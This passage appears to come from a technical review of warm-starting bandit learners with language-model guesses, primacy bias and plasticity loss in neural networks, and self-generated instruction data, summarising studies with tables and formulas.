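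With GPT-3.5 as the source, the reduction fell to 15% over the first 2,000 choices and 8% over all 9,855. Because regret is cumulative, these percentages exaggerate how quickly the warm start's benefit faded as real data accumulated. If the two learners had performed equally after choice 2,000, the gap between their total regret would have stayed fixed, and the drop from 15% to 8% would mean that the cold learner's total regret less than doubled while the number of choices grew almost fivefold. Its mistakes probably continued at a higher rate than that, since nobody can predict every choice a person makes, so the warm start was probably still helping well after choice 2,000.

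Simulated users with partial profiles still produced a reduction over the first 1,000 choices, though a smaller one. The reduction was 19% with full profiles and 15% when the researchers left out demographic details such as age and income but kept each user's COVID-19 and vaccine information. Keeping only the demographic details also gave 15%.

In a second experiment, on appeals for charity donations, GPT-4o supplied both starting data and the "real" answers, which stood in for people's. Starting data from GPT-4o cut regret by 26%, while starting data from three other models cut it by 14% to 17%. Starting data looks more useful when its source resembles the model giving the "real" answers, which is a reason to discount results from any test in which a language model stands in for people.

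Other teams have since used this idea. *LLM-Derived Priors for Thompson Sampling in Cold-Start Comment Recommendation* applies it to new online comments, which have little or no feedback when a system must first decide whether to show them. *LLM-PriorCB* turns a model's estimates into a separate starting point for each option, then updates only the option it picks. *Enhancing Bandit Algorithms with LLMs for Time-varying User Preferences in Streaming Recommendations* (2026) attributes the benefit to exploration on synthetic data, which reduces the need to explore on real users. Exploring less on real users is also dangerous when the starting point is wrong, since the learner in the two-option case failed by exploring too little.

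### Damaging the guesses on purpose

Alamdari and colleagues warned that a badly mistaken language model could in theory leave a learner worse off than a cold start, though they had not seen this happen. In *Jump Start or False Start?*, Bayley, Zhu and colleagues (2026) looked for such cases. They include two of the three researchers behind the original method.

They used the vaccine survey and two others. In one, 1,714 Americans chose which of two immigrants to admit; in the other, about 2,100 chose between holiday destinations. Four language models simulated the respondents: GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 Turbo, and small versions of Llama 3.1 and Qwen 3. The researchers then damaged a share of the synthetic choices by replacing each with either a random choice or the option the model had rejected. They ran each setting ten times.

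The table gives the reduction in regret on the vaccine survey with GPT-4o's choices. A negative number means the warm start did worse than a cold start.

| Share of choices flipped | 1,000 synthetic choices | 3,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 7.8% | 10.9% | 11.5% |
| 30% | 4.2% | 6.6% | 7.5% |
| 40% | 2.2% | 2.9% | 3.0% |
| 50% | −3.9% | −5.0% | −7.8% |
| 70% | −7.9% | −19.5% | −32.4% |

The warm start begins to hurt between 40% and 50%, regardless of the amount of synthetic data. Adding more synthetic data helps a little below that point but does a lot of harm above it.

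Starting data can do harm even when it has no bias, because it can make a learner too confident. In the 50% row, half of the choices were flipped at random, which turns the data into coin tosses that favour no option. A learner trained on this data should begin with almost no preference between options, much like one with a cold start, yet with 10,000 choices its regret was 8% higher. It counted the random choices as 10,000 real observations, so it was slow to learn from real people.

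Random replacement never made the warm start worse than a cold one, even at 70%, the highest level tested. Bayley and colleagues conclude that uninformative errors are less harmful than flips, which they use to represent systematic bias. But a random choice between two options matches the original half the time, so replacing 70% of the choices flips only 35% of them, and flipping 35% directly is also harmless on this survey. With two options, the experiments differ only in how many choices they flip, and neither imitates a model that is consistently wrong about a particular preference.

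The undamaged choices are better evidence for that, because some models were more wrong about people than others. The next table shows how much 10,000 undamaged choices reduced regret, along with an estimate of how far each model's preferences were from the respondents' (lower is closer).

| Model | Vaccines: reduction (distance) | Immigration | Travel |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 11.5% (44.4) | 0.5% (56.2) | 3.8% (26.9) |
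| Llama 3.1 | 10.6% (46.2) | −1.4% (59.2) | 0.8% (28.2) |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 9.5% (51.0) | 0.0% (57.1) | 2.6% (28.1) |
| Qwen 3 | 7.1% (62.3) | 0.2% (56.9) | −2.5% (28.9) |

Real misalignment did much less damage than heavy flipping. The clearest case is Qwen on the travel survey, where the warm start raised regret by 1.4% to 2.5%, depending on the amount of synthetic data. The 95% interval excludes zero with 1,000 and 3,000 synthetic choices but not with 10,000. Llama's loss on immigration is well within its margin of error. These results support the finding that a warm start can hurt without any added noise, but the effects are small.

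The prompt may have caused some of the trouble with travel. The models read that "some states have recently passed policies that weaken democratic principles" before choosing where they would go. The survey did vary the politics of each destination, but this statement may have led the models to give politics more weight than a holidaymaker would.

These experiments also could not easily produce the trap that Zhang and colleagues described. Each person preferred exactly one of the two options shown, so a learner that picked wrongly could infer that the other option was right. This gave it useful evidence in every round, whatever it believed. A learner that finds out only about the option it picks could do much worse from the same starting data.

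### Why more synthetic data can make things worse

Bayley and colleagues reduce the effect of the starting data to one number, the prior error B₀:

B₀² = (θ₀ − θ*)ᵀ A₀ (θ₀ − θ*).

Here θ* is the list of weights that describes real people's preferences, and θ₀ is the list learned from the synthetic data. The matrix A₀ measures how much synthetic data bears on each weight. With a single feature of size 1 and n synthetic choices, B₀ is roughly |θ₀ − θ*| × √n, so the same error in the learned weight gives a larger B₀ when more synthetic choices support it.

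Flipping a share p of the choices shrinks the learned weight to (1 − 2p) of its true size, so at p = 30% the learner estimates that people care 40% as much as they do. Ignoring random error, B₀ is about 2p|θ*|√n. If the model's preferences differ from people's by δ, B₀ is about δ√n even without flips. Collecting more synthetic data doesn't reduce δ, so this part of the prior error keeps growing. This is consistent with Lambert's rule of thumb that synthetic data has low noise and high bias.

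A cold learner also has a prior error, of size |θ*|, because it starts with every weight at zero, though with almost no confidence. The theory therefore guarantees a better regret bound for the warm start if its B₀ is smaller than |θ*|. This condition is sufficient but very cautious. With one feature and 10,000 choices, it requires 2p × 100 < 1, a flip rate under 0.5%. Spreading the choices over a hundred features raises the limit to about 5%, far below the 40% at which the vaccine warm start was helping. The formula explains the direction of the effects well, but it can't be used to find the flip rate at which a warm start begins to do harm.

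B₀ ranked the models better. The distances in the table are estimates of B₀, and in every survey, a smaller distance went with a larger reduction in regret. Luck probably played a part, since the immigration results differ by much less than their margins of error. Distances also aren't comparable between surveys. Qwen's distance was 28.9 on travel, where starting from its guesses did harm, and 62.3 on vaccines, where it gave a 7% benefit. Calculating B₀ also requires real people's choices, so a developer cannot use it to screen a starting point before any human data exists.

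The models also change over time. Choices generated by GPT-3.5 Turbo in early 2025 cut regret on the immigration survey by 4.0%, but choices generated by the same product about nine months later cut it by 0.04%. A warm start that passed a test may therefore need to be tested again months later.

### Asking for a trade-off instead of thousands of choices

In *Agentic-Priors*, Arcanjo and colleagues ask a language model a few questions about each new user instead of having it simulate choices. For example, they ask how many Swiss francs this traveller would pay to save an hour. They convert the answers into weights in a logit model, which uses each option's weighted features to calculate the probability that the person chooses it. They centre a bell curve of fixed width on each weight and update the curve with Bayes' rule as the person makes choices.

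They tested this on seven sets of choices: intercity travel in Switzerland, everyday trips in London, new cars in the United States and in China, electric cars, beer, and credit cards. For each they held out 100 people. Before any choices were observed, the model's prior was 5 to 40 percentage points more accurate at predicting what people would pick than an uninformed prior centred on zero. The 40-point gain was for the London trips, where accuracy rose from 22% to 62%. Part of that gain reflects how poorly the uninformed prior did, since guessing at random among the four ways to travel would have been right 25% of the time.

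On the London trips, electric cars and beer, a single observed choice closed the gap in accuracy. The model's prior still gave better probabilities, as measured by log-loss (the average negative log of the probability given to the person's actual choice). On Swiss travel, American cars and credit cards, the prior still had an accuracy lead of 2 to 4 points at the end of the test.

The researchers measured the value of the language model's prior by surveying other people in each data set, fitting a standard statistical model to their choices, and enlarging the survey until the fitted model predicted new users better than the prior did. This took between about 6 and 40 people when predictions were scored by log-loss. When they were scored by accuracy, it took about 6 at most, except for beer, where it took about 65. These numbers are small for a company that expects thousands of users, which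 is a strong reason to run a small survey early.

Here too, the order in which each person's choices arrived did not depend on what the learner believed, so a wrong guess could not prevent the learner from seeing the data that would correct it. Under those conditions, the data soon overrides a weak prior.

### Why the model's own confidence blocks learning

The researchers also asked the language model for a plausible range for each quantity and used it to set the width of the bell curve. They tested this only on the Swiss travel data. With the ranges as stated, the learner gained little from seeing choices. Widening them 4-fold helped, but they had to be about 16 times as wide before the learner improved as fast as it did with the fixed width.

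The arithmetic of Bayesian updating shows why width matters so much. Take an estimate with a prior of standard deviation s, and observations that each carry random error of standard deviation τ. After n observations, the weight on the data is

n / (n + τ²/s²).

The prior therefore counts as τ²/s² imaginary observations. Because s is squared, making the prior 16 times wider divides that number by 256, so a prior that counted as 256 choices would count as one. The formula is exact for ordinary averages and approximate for the logit model, where it still gives the right scale. A learner sees only a handful of a traveller's choices, so a modestly overconfident prior can outweigh all of them.

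| Prior, Swiss travel | Accuracy before any choice | Accuracy after six | Log-loss before any choice | Log-loss after six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's ranges as stated | 66.5% | 70.1% | 0.883 | 0.842 |
| Ranges widened 16-fold | 54.7% | 72.8% | 0.975 | 0.618 |
| Fixed width | 62.5% | 72.4% | 0.853 | 0.624 |

With the ranges as stated, log-loss barely improved over six choices. Accuracy suffered much less, ending about 2 points below that of the fixed-width prior. The learner could mostly predict which option a traveller would pick but could not learn how confident to be. That confidence depends on the size of the weights, and the researchers had set their overall scale with a constant. A narrow prior may therefore have kept the learner from correcting the researchers' choice of scale as well as the model's guesses.

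Asking the model eight times and using the spread of its answers did not help either. The answers varied too little, and log-loss after six choices was still 0.765. The spread comes from random word sampling rather than from how little information the model has about the person, so a model can give nearly the same wrong answer eight times.

### Ways to loosen a bad start

The fixed broad prior is the simplest remedy. It needs little human data, since Arcanjo and colleagues chose its width on a separate group of Swiss travellers and kept it for the other six data sets. But it is crude because it treats every preference as equally uncertain. When the team kept the model's guesses but took the spread from a population survey, final accuracy rose from 71% to 78% on credit cards and from 74% to 78% on beer.

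A broad prior also doesn't make up for a guess that is far off. An older model, Gemma 3 12B, stated such large sums of money that its prior for Swiss travel had a log-loss of about 1.95 before learning from any choices, compared with 1.09 for the uninformed prior. Its accuracy was only 5 points below the main model's, so it would have looked nearly as good if judged on accuracy alone.

A more ambitious remedy is to weight the model's predictions by how accurate they have been. In *Calibration-Gated LLM Pseudo-Observations for Online Contextual Bandits* (2026), Pershin, Golovanov and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini throughout learning instead of only at the start. After each of the learner's picks, GPT-4o-mini predicted what the other options would have earned, and the learner added those predictions as observations with a reduced weight. In the gated version, the weight was 0.3 × exp(−10E), where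 E is a running average of the model's squared error on the options the learner did pick.

On a news recommendation task, regret after 100 rounds was 32 without the model, 26 with a constant weight of 0.1, and 33 with the gate. Each figure comes from a single run, so the differences may be chance. Pershin and colleagues report that E settled between 0.05 and 0.08, which by the formula gives a weight of 0.13 to 0.18. The gate would therefore have given the model more weight than the constant 0.1 did, which conflicts with their explanation that the gate suppressed the model's useful guesses.

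A low squared error is also weak evidence of knowledge on this task. Only about 38% of rounds had a clicked article among the five on offer, so a typical article had about an 8% chance of being clicked. Predicting 8% every time would produce an error of about 0.07, which is within the range that the model achieved. The gate also measures error only on options that the learner picks, so it would miss a mistake about an option that the learner avoids.

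The constant weight did best in this short test, but its synthetic data never stops arriving, which would be a flaw in a longer one. An option that the learner picks in one round out of five receives four predictions for every real result, so at a weight of 0.1 the predictions make up 0.4 of every 1.4 units of evidence, or 29%, however long the system runs. For an option picked once in a hundred rounds, the share is 91%. Any consistent error in the predictions therefore continues to affect the learner's estimates, whereas the influence of a fixed-size warm start shrinks as long as the learner keeps trying the option. Letting the weight decay over time would address this, and the researchers propose such schedules but report no results for them.

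The wording of the request mattered at least as much as the weight. With the same constant weight, asking what reward each unpicked article would have produced gave a regret of 35, while asking whether this reader would click each article gave 26.

Zhang and colleagues use real feedback to decide how much weight to give the starting data. Their algorithm trains several versions of the learner, ranging from one that ignores the starting data to one that uses nothing else, and follows whichever has done best on real results so far. In a small share of rounds, it picks an option at random instead. It divides each observed loss by the probability of having picked that option, so that rarely tried options count fully when the versions are compared. They prove that the result is never much worse than learning from real feedback alone, and across hundreds of data sets, with good and bad starting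 data mixed together, it beat the alternatives overall. This is the most dependable of the remedies, though its random picks will sometimes be worse than the option it would otherwise have chosen.

Forgetting old evidence works without any comparison. *ParetoBandit* (Taberner-Miller, 2026) describes a learner that sends each prompt to one of three language models and starts from past quality scores. It multiplies the weight of old evidence by 0.997 per request, so the starting data keeps 5% of its weight after 1,000 requests. A neglected option's allowance doubles about every 460 requests, up to a 14-fold limit. In the two-option trap, by contrast, B's allowance grew by less than 40% between round 1,000 and round 490,000.

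She then tested five starts of different quality, counting each as 10, 100 or 1,000 observations. Starting data from mathematics questions alone still beat a cold start, even though all three models scored about the same on those questions. Only the start that swapped the scores of the best and worst models did harm, and the harm grew with the number of observations it counted as. Median regret was 78 at 10 observations, the same as with a cold start, then 90 at 100 and 107 at 1,000. With correct scores, regret fell from 65 at 10 observations to 56 at 1,000.

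As in the vaccine experiment, starting from a language model's guesses did worse than starting without them only when the guesses were wrong about which option was better, or nearly so. The scores came from another language model's judgements of quality, so they are little evidence of how often a model would be that wrong about people. All the learners in the test used forgetting, so the test also doesn't show how much forgetting limited the damage. Forgetting has the drawback that real evidence fades as fast as synthetic evidence, so it suits a changing market better than a stable preference.

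All of these remedies depend on a separate learner whose confidence a developer can adjust. Arcanjo and colleagues also tried working without one, by putting a person's past choices into the language model's prompt and asking it to predict the next. This method was never significantly better than the explicit prior, and on four of the seven data sets it fell further behind as choices accumulated, by up to 17 points. A developer using it can't widen the prior 16-fold, because the language model determines how much a few observed choices change its initial predictions.

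## Networks trained on the wrong data first

The order of the data made no difference in the counting example, but it can in a neural network, because each update starts from the weights that earlier batches produced. A primacy effect occurs when early data influences the final result more than the same data would have later. Most experiments on this effect use simulated robots, small image classifiers and language models, so applying their results to reward models takes some care.

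### Agents that could not use their own data

In *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues gave the effect its name in this field. They trained an agent to make a simulated four-legged robot run. The agent stored each step in a replay buffer and normally updated its networks once per step, using random samples from that buffer. In a test they called heavy priming, the agent collected 100 data points, updated its networks 100,000 times on those alone, and then trained as usual. It still had not recovered after almost a million further steps.

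Those 100 points made up about 0.01% of the data, but about 9% of all updates used only them, so the test shows the harm of extreme repetition as much as the harm of coming first. Ordinary training has a milder version of the same problem. If an agent samples evenly from a growing buffer, the expected number of times it has reused a data point collected at step i is proportional to ln(T/i), where T is the current step. After a million steps, it has reused a point from step 1,000 about ten times as often as one from step 500,000.

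A second experiment comes closer to isolating the effect of data order. An agent that made nine updates per step performed badly on the same task. The researchers gave all the data it had collected to a new agent with random weights, which learned quickly and approached the best possible performance. The data was therefore good enough, and the problem was the state of the first agent's networks. The new agent received all the data at once, while the first had started with a small early sample.

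This suggested fixing the problem by periodically resetting the network's last layers to random weights (or the whole network, if it is small) while keeping the buffer. For one agent that learned control tasks from images, resets raised the typical score from 569 to 762 out of 1,000. Resets helped most where the agent reused its data heavily, and at 32 updates per step they more than doubled another agent's score. Emptying the buffer as well greatly hurt performance, because the agent then had no data to relearn from.

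### Overfitting or a lost ability to learn

Nikishin and colleagues blamed overfitting, meaning that the networks had fitted their first data too closely. Hussing, Voelcker and colleagues (2024) repeated the priming test on a simpler task in *Dissecting Deep RL with High Update Ratios* and disputed this explanation. Agents with more priming took longer to start learning, but they could still learn. An overfitted network should also predict accurately on data it has seen, but these networks predicted absurdly large rewards even for actions in their own data.

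The likely cause was feedback in the network that predicts the total reward an action will eventually bring. Its training targets include its own predictions for the next step, so if it overestimates an action the agent has never tried, the error enters the next target, and the momentum in the training algorithm increases it further. Hussing and colleagues stopped this growth by rescaling the network's internal features to a fixed length. After 100,000 priming updates, an agent with this change started learning immediately. The researchers also saw predictions grow out of control at arbitrary points in ordinary training with many updates per step, which makes "primacy" a doubtful name for the problem.

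The effect looks mostly like a delay, since new data did eventually correct the agents. But some runs got stuck, with internal features that had collapsed into a few dimensions. Hussing and colleagues suggest this collapse may explain the original failure to recover.

Researchers have since moved towards a broader explanation called loss of plasticity, a decline in a network's ability to learn anything new. Klein, Luther and colleagues (2024), in *Plasticity Loss in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, survey the field's shift from early overfitting to symptoms that are easier to measure, such as units that barely respond to any input, growing weights and collapsing features. They consider changing data the most likely cause but say the mechanism remains unclear. They think heavy reuse of data amplifies the problem but is unlikely to be its main cause.

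Growing weights can slow learning. With Adam, a widely used training algorithm, the size of an update depends mainly on the learning rate η and very little on the size of the weights θ. The relative change in the network is therefore roughly η/‖θ‖, where ‖θ‖ is the overall size of the weights. If the weights double in size, each update changes the network half as much, so correcting what it learned early takes correspondingly longer. Lyle, Sokar and colleagues (2025), in *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?*, call this ratio the effective learning rate. They found that raising it again partway through training helped networks overcome the effects of irrelevant early data, but that it had to be lowered afterwards so that the networks could make fine adjustments.

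Lyle and colleagues also distinguish loss of plasticity from primacy bias. A network that has lost plasticity may be unable to fit the new data, while one with primacy bias can fit it but does worse on examples it hasn't seen than a network that started from random weights. A developer who watched only the training loss on human labels would miss primacy bias.

Long training can reduce plasticity even if the mix of data never changes. In *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026) trained language models on eight languages in rotation, with 5 billion tokens of each at a time. After each full round, they tested how fast a copy of the model could learn Vietnamese. Models with 5 million and 12 million parameters got slower after the first round, while one with 83 million slowed only after the seventh. The researchers also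 trained three models on a constant mixture of all eight languages, and these eventually got slower too.

None of the usual symptoms explained the decline in learning. The 106-million-parameter model's weights shrank between the eighth and twentieth rounds while its learning got worse, and the 12-million-parameter model kept declining after its share of inactive units had stopped rising. Counting inactive units therefore does not reliably test whether a network can still learn.

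### How the effect changes with size

Harwani and Zheng (2026), in *Sequential Pretraining Favors Large Models*, define a measure of the lasting harm from a bad start, which they call primacy sensitivity:

Δ(N) = lim (t → ∞) [ loss after other data first − loss after target data first ].

N is the number of parameters and t is the number of training steps. Both losses are measured on the target data, the data the developer wants the model to learn. The second phase of training is the same in both cases. The formula takes the gap between the losses after unlimited further training, so it measures only residue, not delay. In practice, the researchers stopped training when performance on the target data had levelled off.

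The first experiments used small image classifiers, which learned to recognise handwritten digits, clothing or Japanese characters. The network given a bad start spent its first 30,000 updates memorising random labels. Over the next 120,000 updates, three in four used correct labels and the rest used a new set of random labels. The comparison network had correct labels for all of the first 30,000 updates.

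Narrow networks trained first on random labels ended up much less accurate on the real task than those that weren't, even though they were large enough to learn it well. The gap fell sharply as the networks got wider and almost disappeared in the widest. By the end, networks of every size did badly on the random labels, so the narrow ones had lost most of what they had memorised but were still less accurate because they had memorised it. An auditor who checked only whether a reward model still reproduced its early labels could miss this kind of damage.

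*Lost but not erased* (2026) describes speech models that kept traces of a first language after losing any measurable skill in it. These traces gave the models a basis for future learning, so a lasting effect of early data is not always harmful.

Harwani and Zheng compared the units that were most active after training on random labels with those most active after training on the real task. The two sets overlapped less in wider networks, which suggests that a wide network learns the real task mostly with units it had not used for the random labels, while a narrow network has to reuse the same units. This is only a correlation, and the pattern was less regular among the top few units.

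They then trained language models with 100 million, 500 million and 1 billion parameters. Each spent the first half of its training on English, code, mathematics, German or Finnish, and the second half mostly on English. At all three sizes, the models that started on something other than English ended up fitting English worse.

This may differ from the image results, where size made the problem go away, because the language models got more training data as they grew, with 18,000 steps for the smallest and 86,000 for the largest. The image task stayed the same, so wider networks had more spare capacity. Harwani and Zheng argue that even the largest language model was still short of capacity for the amount it had to learn. On this view, the effect depends on a network's size relative to its data.

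The amount of English could also explain the language results. The models that started on English spent 87.5% of their steps on it, compared with 37.5% for the others. This difference would not matter if every model had finished learning, and Harwani and Zheng report that each half of training was largely sufficient for that. But the largest model saw only about 1.4 bytes of text per parameter. According to *Forgetting in Language Models* (Marek, Cho and colleagues, 2026), training that makes the best use of computing power takes 7 to 20 tokens per parameter, and a token of ordinary text is usually several bytes long. The models may simply have needed more English. The shuffled-order comparison described earlier would separate the two explanations.

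The image experiments are less open to this objection. Networks trained on the wrong data first still received 90,000 updates with correct labels, compared with 120,000 for the others, and training continued until accuracy levelled off.

### Mixing in later data from the start

Harwani and Zheng propose a remedy they call Exposure Therapy. Before training, the developer sets aside a fixed sample of the data planned for later, here 10% of the English text. At each step, the program has a 30% chance of replacing the planned batch with a batch from the sample. The sample also stays in the later data, so the method needs no extra data or steps.

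In the billion-parameter models, this reduced the English loss for every type of first-half data. It also lowered the average loss across English and the first-half data, so any increase in loss on the first-half data was smaller than the decrease on English. In a separate test on text classifiers, the smallest classifiers needed exposure rates of 20% to 30% to recover nine-tenths of the accuracy they would have had with the target data first, while larger ones needed little or no exposure.

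Here too, the amount of English and the order of training change together. The 30% rate raises the English share of training from 37.5% to about 56%. That could explain part of the gain on English. It could also explain part of the gain on the average, which counts both kinds of text equally, because 56% is closer to an even split. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that mixing works in practice than that primacy is the reason it works.

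For preference data, the equivalent would be to include some human labels in the first batches instead of waiting until the synthetic ones run out. Including them early may also help the model retain them. *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning* (2026) found that when data from a later training stage was mixed into pretraining, models retained that data better after further training on something else. Presumably the same would hold for synthetic data that carries a mistaken assumption, so early data deserves particular scrutiny.

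### Forgetting works in the opposite direction

New data can overwrite what a network learned before. This problem, called forgetting, is more familiar than the lasting influence of early data. Marek and colleagues trained a 2-million-parameter model on four number tasks in turn: addition, reversing digits, sorting digits and a variant of addition. As the model learned each new task, its accuracy on the earlier ones collapsed.

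How much a network forgets depends on its spare capacity. Marek and colleagues trained small models mainly on English and then on Spanish, with a penalty for changing their predictions on text like their earlier training data. A model that had seen 20 tokens per parameter could improve at Spanish without getting worse at English, but one that had seen 17,000 could improve at Spanish only by getting worse at English. Spare capacity therefore makes room for the new data, as in the wide image networks, but also lets old behaviour survive alongside the new.

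Old behaviour can also survive because a developer trains the model to keep it. Marek and colleagues had the model generate examples of its earlier tasks and trained it on those along with each new task, which stopped it from forgetting the earlier ones. This method is useful when the old behaviour is right, but a developer who used it while trying to correct a reward would also be training the model to keep its old mistakes.

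Bhandari, Fay and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Uniform Forgetting*, come closest to testing the effect of training order in preference learning. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with DPO on two objectives in turn, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, then repeated the training with only the order reversed. The table gives the final share of test pairs on which training had moved the model towards the preferred answer, where 50% means no overall change.

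| Data set | Objective | Trained first | Trained last |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Harmlessness | 61.4% | 59.7% |
| HH-RLHF | Helpfulness | 55.4% | 57.8% |
| HelpSteer2 | Verbosity | 80.1% | 83.9% |
| HelpSteer2 | Coherence | 57.0% | 59.8% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Harmlessness | 95.9% | 95.4% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Helpfulness | 57.4% | 58.7% |
| UltraFeedback | Instruction following | 87.8% | 87.9% |
| UltraFeedback | Honesty | 84.1% | 86.0% |

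Six of the eight objectives ended slightly higher when they came last, the opposite of a primacy effect. The largest difference was 3.8 points. Chance could account for much of the pattern, since each test used about 400 to 1,000 pairs and training used a single random seed.

Final scores can differ only slightly even when scores change a lot during training. On HH-RLHF, helpfulness reached 66.1% after its own training, then fell to 55.4% after harmlessness training, losing about two-thirds of its gain. On UltraFeedback, training on either objective also improved the other, so nothing was lost. The outcome depended more on how the two objectives were related than on which came first.

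The two objectives differed, but Bhandari and colleagues found no pairs in HH-RLHF whose labels conflicted between them. Human labels that correct a language model's mistakes would conflict with the earlier labels, at least on the disputed pairs, so the experiment is only a partial guide.

### An inference about reward models

None of these experiments trained a reward model on synthetic labels and then on human labels that contradicted them, so what follows is an inference from related cases.

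A typical reward model resembles the wide image networks in size. *Skywork-Reward* (2024) trained models with 8 billion and 27 billion parameters on 80,000 preference pairs, or 100,000 parameters per pair for the smaller model. A preference label carries at most one bit of information. Marek and colleagues estimate a language model's capacity at 2 to 4 bits per parameter, which is at least 16 billion bits for the smaller model, so 80,000 labels seem unlikely to use up the capacity that later labels need.

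Reward models also mostly lack the other conditions for a strong primacy effect. The primed agents trained on a tiny sample thousands of times, whereas the Skywork models passed through their data twice. A single pass is more common, and *Command A* (2025), which describes a language model for businesses, reports that its reward model's performance collapsed on a second pass. A reward model learns from fixed labels instead of its own predictions, so the runaway that Hussing and colleagues found has no obvious way to start. Synthetic labels are also mostly sensible, unlike the random labels in the image tests, so much of what a model learns from them should still apply when human labels arrive.

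Nikishin and colleagues expected early data to do less harm when a learner does not collect its own data. That condition holds for a single training run on a fixed set of labels, but selective data collection remains a danger in a project where each reward shapes the answers that people compare next. Still, the results on training order, taken together, give little reason to predict lock-in from order alone.

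This inference could fail in several ways. A base model may already have little spare capacity or a reduced ability to learn. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues extrapolate from their small models to estimate that a model with 7 billion parameters would start to lose plasticity after about 9 trillion tokens, or 1,300 per parameter. Marek and colleagues note that developers train some small models on up to 60,000 tokens per parameter. The ratio of parameters to labels also varies, and an 8-billion-parameter model has only about 300 parameters for each of the 26 million pairs used for *Skywork-Reward-V2*. *Sample-efficient LLM Optimization with Reset Replay* (2025) reports that inactive units built up quickly during ordinary DPO training of two 3-billion-parameter models, and that resets kept their number down. Inactive units are a weak sign of lost plasticity, as the language experiments showed,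 but the result suggests that preference training can also reduce plasticity.

A reward model's first data is its base model's pretraining data, and synthetic labels come late. In *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) studied language models trained by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. The models' internal features barely changed after pretraining, and training on a mixture of problems mostly improved performance on the easier ones. Long training on hard problems did change the features, but the models then began to forget the easy problems. If reward models behave similarly, the order of training would do more to preserve the base model's leanings than the influence of the first synthetic labels. The gaps between Llama-based and Gemma-based reward models are consistent with the base model's leanings persisting.

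The training schedule can also create or cancel an order effect. The Command A team trained its reward model first on about 4 million pairs relabelled by other reward models, then on about 350,000 better pairs, labelled partly from human preferences. The peak learning rate was 13 times lower in the second stage, which by itself would favour the early labels. But the batches were also 64 times smaller, so by rough arithmetic each later pair could move the weights about five times as far as an early one.

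A developer who suspects an order effect can remove it by going back to the base model and training again on all the labels in shuffled order, much as Nikishin and colleagues reset their agents and kept the buffer. This is fairly easy because reward-model training is short. It removes any influence the synthetic labels gained by coming first, but not the influence they have because of their number. The base model's influence also remains, because the new run starts from the same weights.

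## Instructions and answers a model writes for its own training

A language model often writes both the questions and the answers in its synthetic training data. *Self-Instruct* (Wang, Kordi and colleagues, 2022) showed how to produce both from 175 tasks written by people. It used GPT-3, which OpenAI had trained to predict text but not to follow requests. When given an instruction, GPT-3 usually produced irrelevant or repetitive text and failed to stop where it should have.

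### From 175 tasks to 52,000

The researchers and their labmates wrote the seed data, with one worked example for each task. To get new tasks, a program showed GPT-3 a list of eight existing instructions, six from the human set and two that GPT-3 had written earlier, and had it add more. By the end, people had written only about one in 300 of the instructions in the pool, but theirs still made up three-quarters of each prompt. The seed writers' idea of a suitable task therefore influenced the new tasks throughout, while GPT-3's prior determined how the list continued.

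GPT-3 next wrote an input for each task that needed one, and then an answer. Its prior was least constrained in the answers, because nobody compared them with what a person would have written. The prior also affected the inputs. When the task was to spot grammatical errors, GPT-3 mostly wrote sentences that had none. For tasks with a short list of permitted answers, Wang and colleagues therefore had GPT-3 list the answers first and then write an input to fit each one.

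The researchers' own assumptions entered the data through the filter. It rejected any new instruction with a ROUGE-L similarity of 0.7 or more to an existing one. ROUGE-L measures, from 0 to 1, how far two texts share the same words in the same order. The filter also rejected tasks that mentioned images or graphs, and examples that had the same input but different answers. None of these rules checked whether an answer was right, so wrong answers could stay in the data if GPT-3 gave them consistently.

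The process produced 52,445 instructions and 82,439 worked examples. One of the researchers checked 200 of the examples and found that 92% described a valid task but only 58% had an acceptable answer. At least one part was faulty in 46% of them.

Wang and colleagues then fine-tuned GPT-3 on this data. On 119 unfamiliar tasks, its overlap with reference answers rose from 6.8 to 39.9 out of 100, almost matching the 40.8 of an early InstructGPT model that OpenAI had trained on human demonstrations. Human raters put it 5% behind that model on 252 new instructions. Its ratings nearly stopped improving once the training data reached about 16,000 instructions.

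GPT-3 improved a lot after fine-tuning on its own output, even though almost half of that output was faulty. It had written the output with examples in its prompt, and fine-tuning taught it to behave the same way without them. Even the wrong answers mostly had the right format. The gain is therefore poor evidence that GPT-3 got better at judging answers. Wang and colleagues warned that repeating the process could amplify social biases.

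### A stronger writer brings its own conventions

Since the answers were the weakest part, the researchers also had a newer InstructGPT model, text-davinci-003, rewrite them all. GPT-3 did 10% better in human ratings after training on the new versions. *Principle-Driven Self-Alignment of Language Models from Scratch with Minimal Human Supervision* (2023) reports that the developers of Alpaca, an assistant built on Meta's LLaMA, used the Self-Instruct method but took both tasks and answers from text-davinci-003.

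This changed whose assumptions the data carried. GPT-3 had learned only from text, while OpenAI had also trained its InstructGPT models to give answers that people liked. A student (a model that trains on another model's output) would presumably pick up conventions from that training, such as how long an answer should be and when to refuse, and so learn indirectly from another company's human feedback.

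In *LLM See, LLM Do*, Shimabucoro, Ruder and colleagues (2024) tested how much it matters which model writes the training answers. They had Meta's LLaMa2-7B and the larger Mixtral-8x7B answer the same 52,000 Alpaca prompts. They then trained each model on each set of answers and had the trained models judge other models' answers.

| Student | Writer of its training answers | Preferred answers that came from LLaMa2-based models | Agreement with people |
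|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMa2-7B | none (before training) | 47.0% | 51.9% |
| LLaMa2-7B | LLaMa2-7B | 47.8% | 50.4% |
| LLaMa2-7B | Mixtral | 43.7% | 56.5% |
| Mixtral | none (before training) | 39.4% | 67.3% |
| Mixtral | LLaMa2-7B | 43.8% | 57.4% |
| Mixtral | Mixtral | 38.7% | 68.1% |

Every student moved towards the family of the model that wrote its data. Shimabucoro and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the student's own base model matters more than the data. The table alone does not support this, because changing the writer moves the LLaMa2 share by 4 to 5 points, and so does changing the student while keeping the writer.

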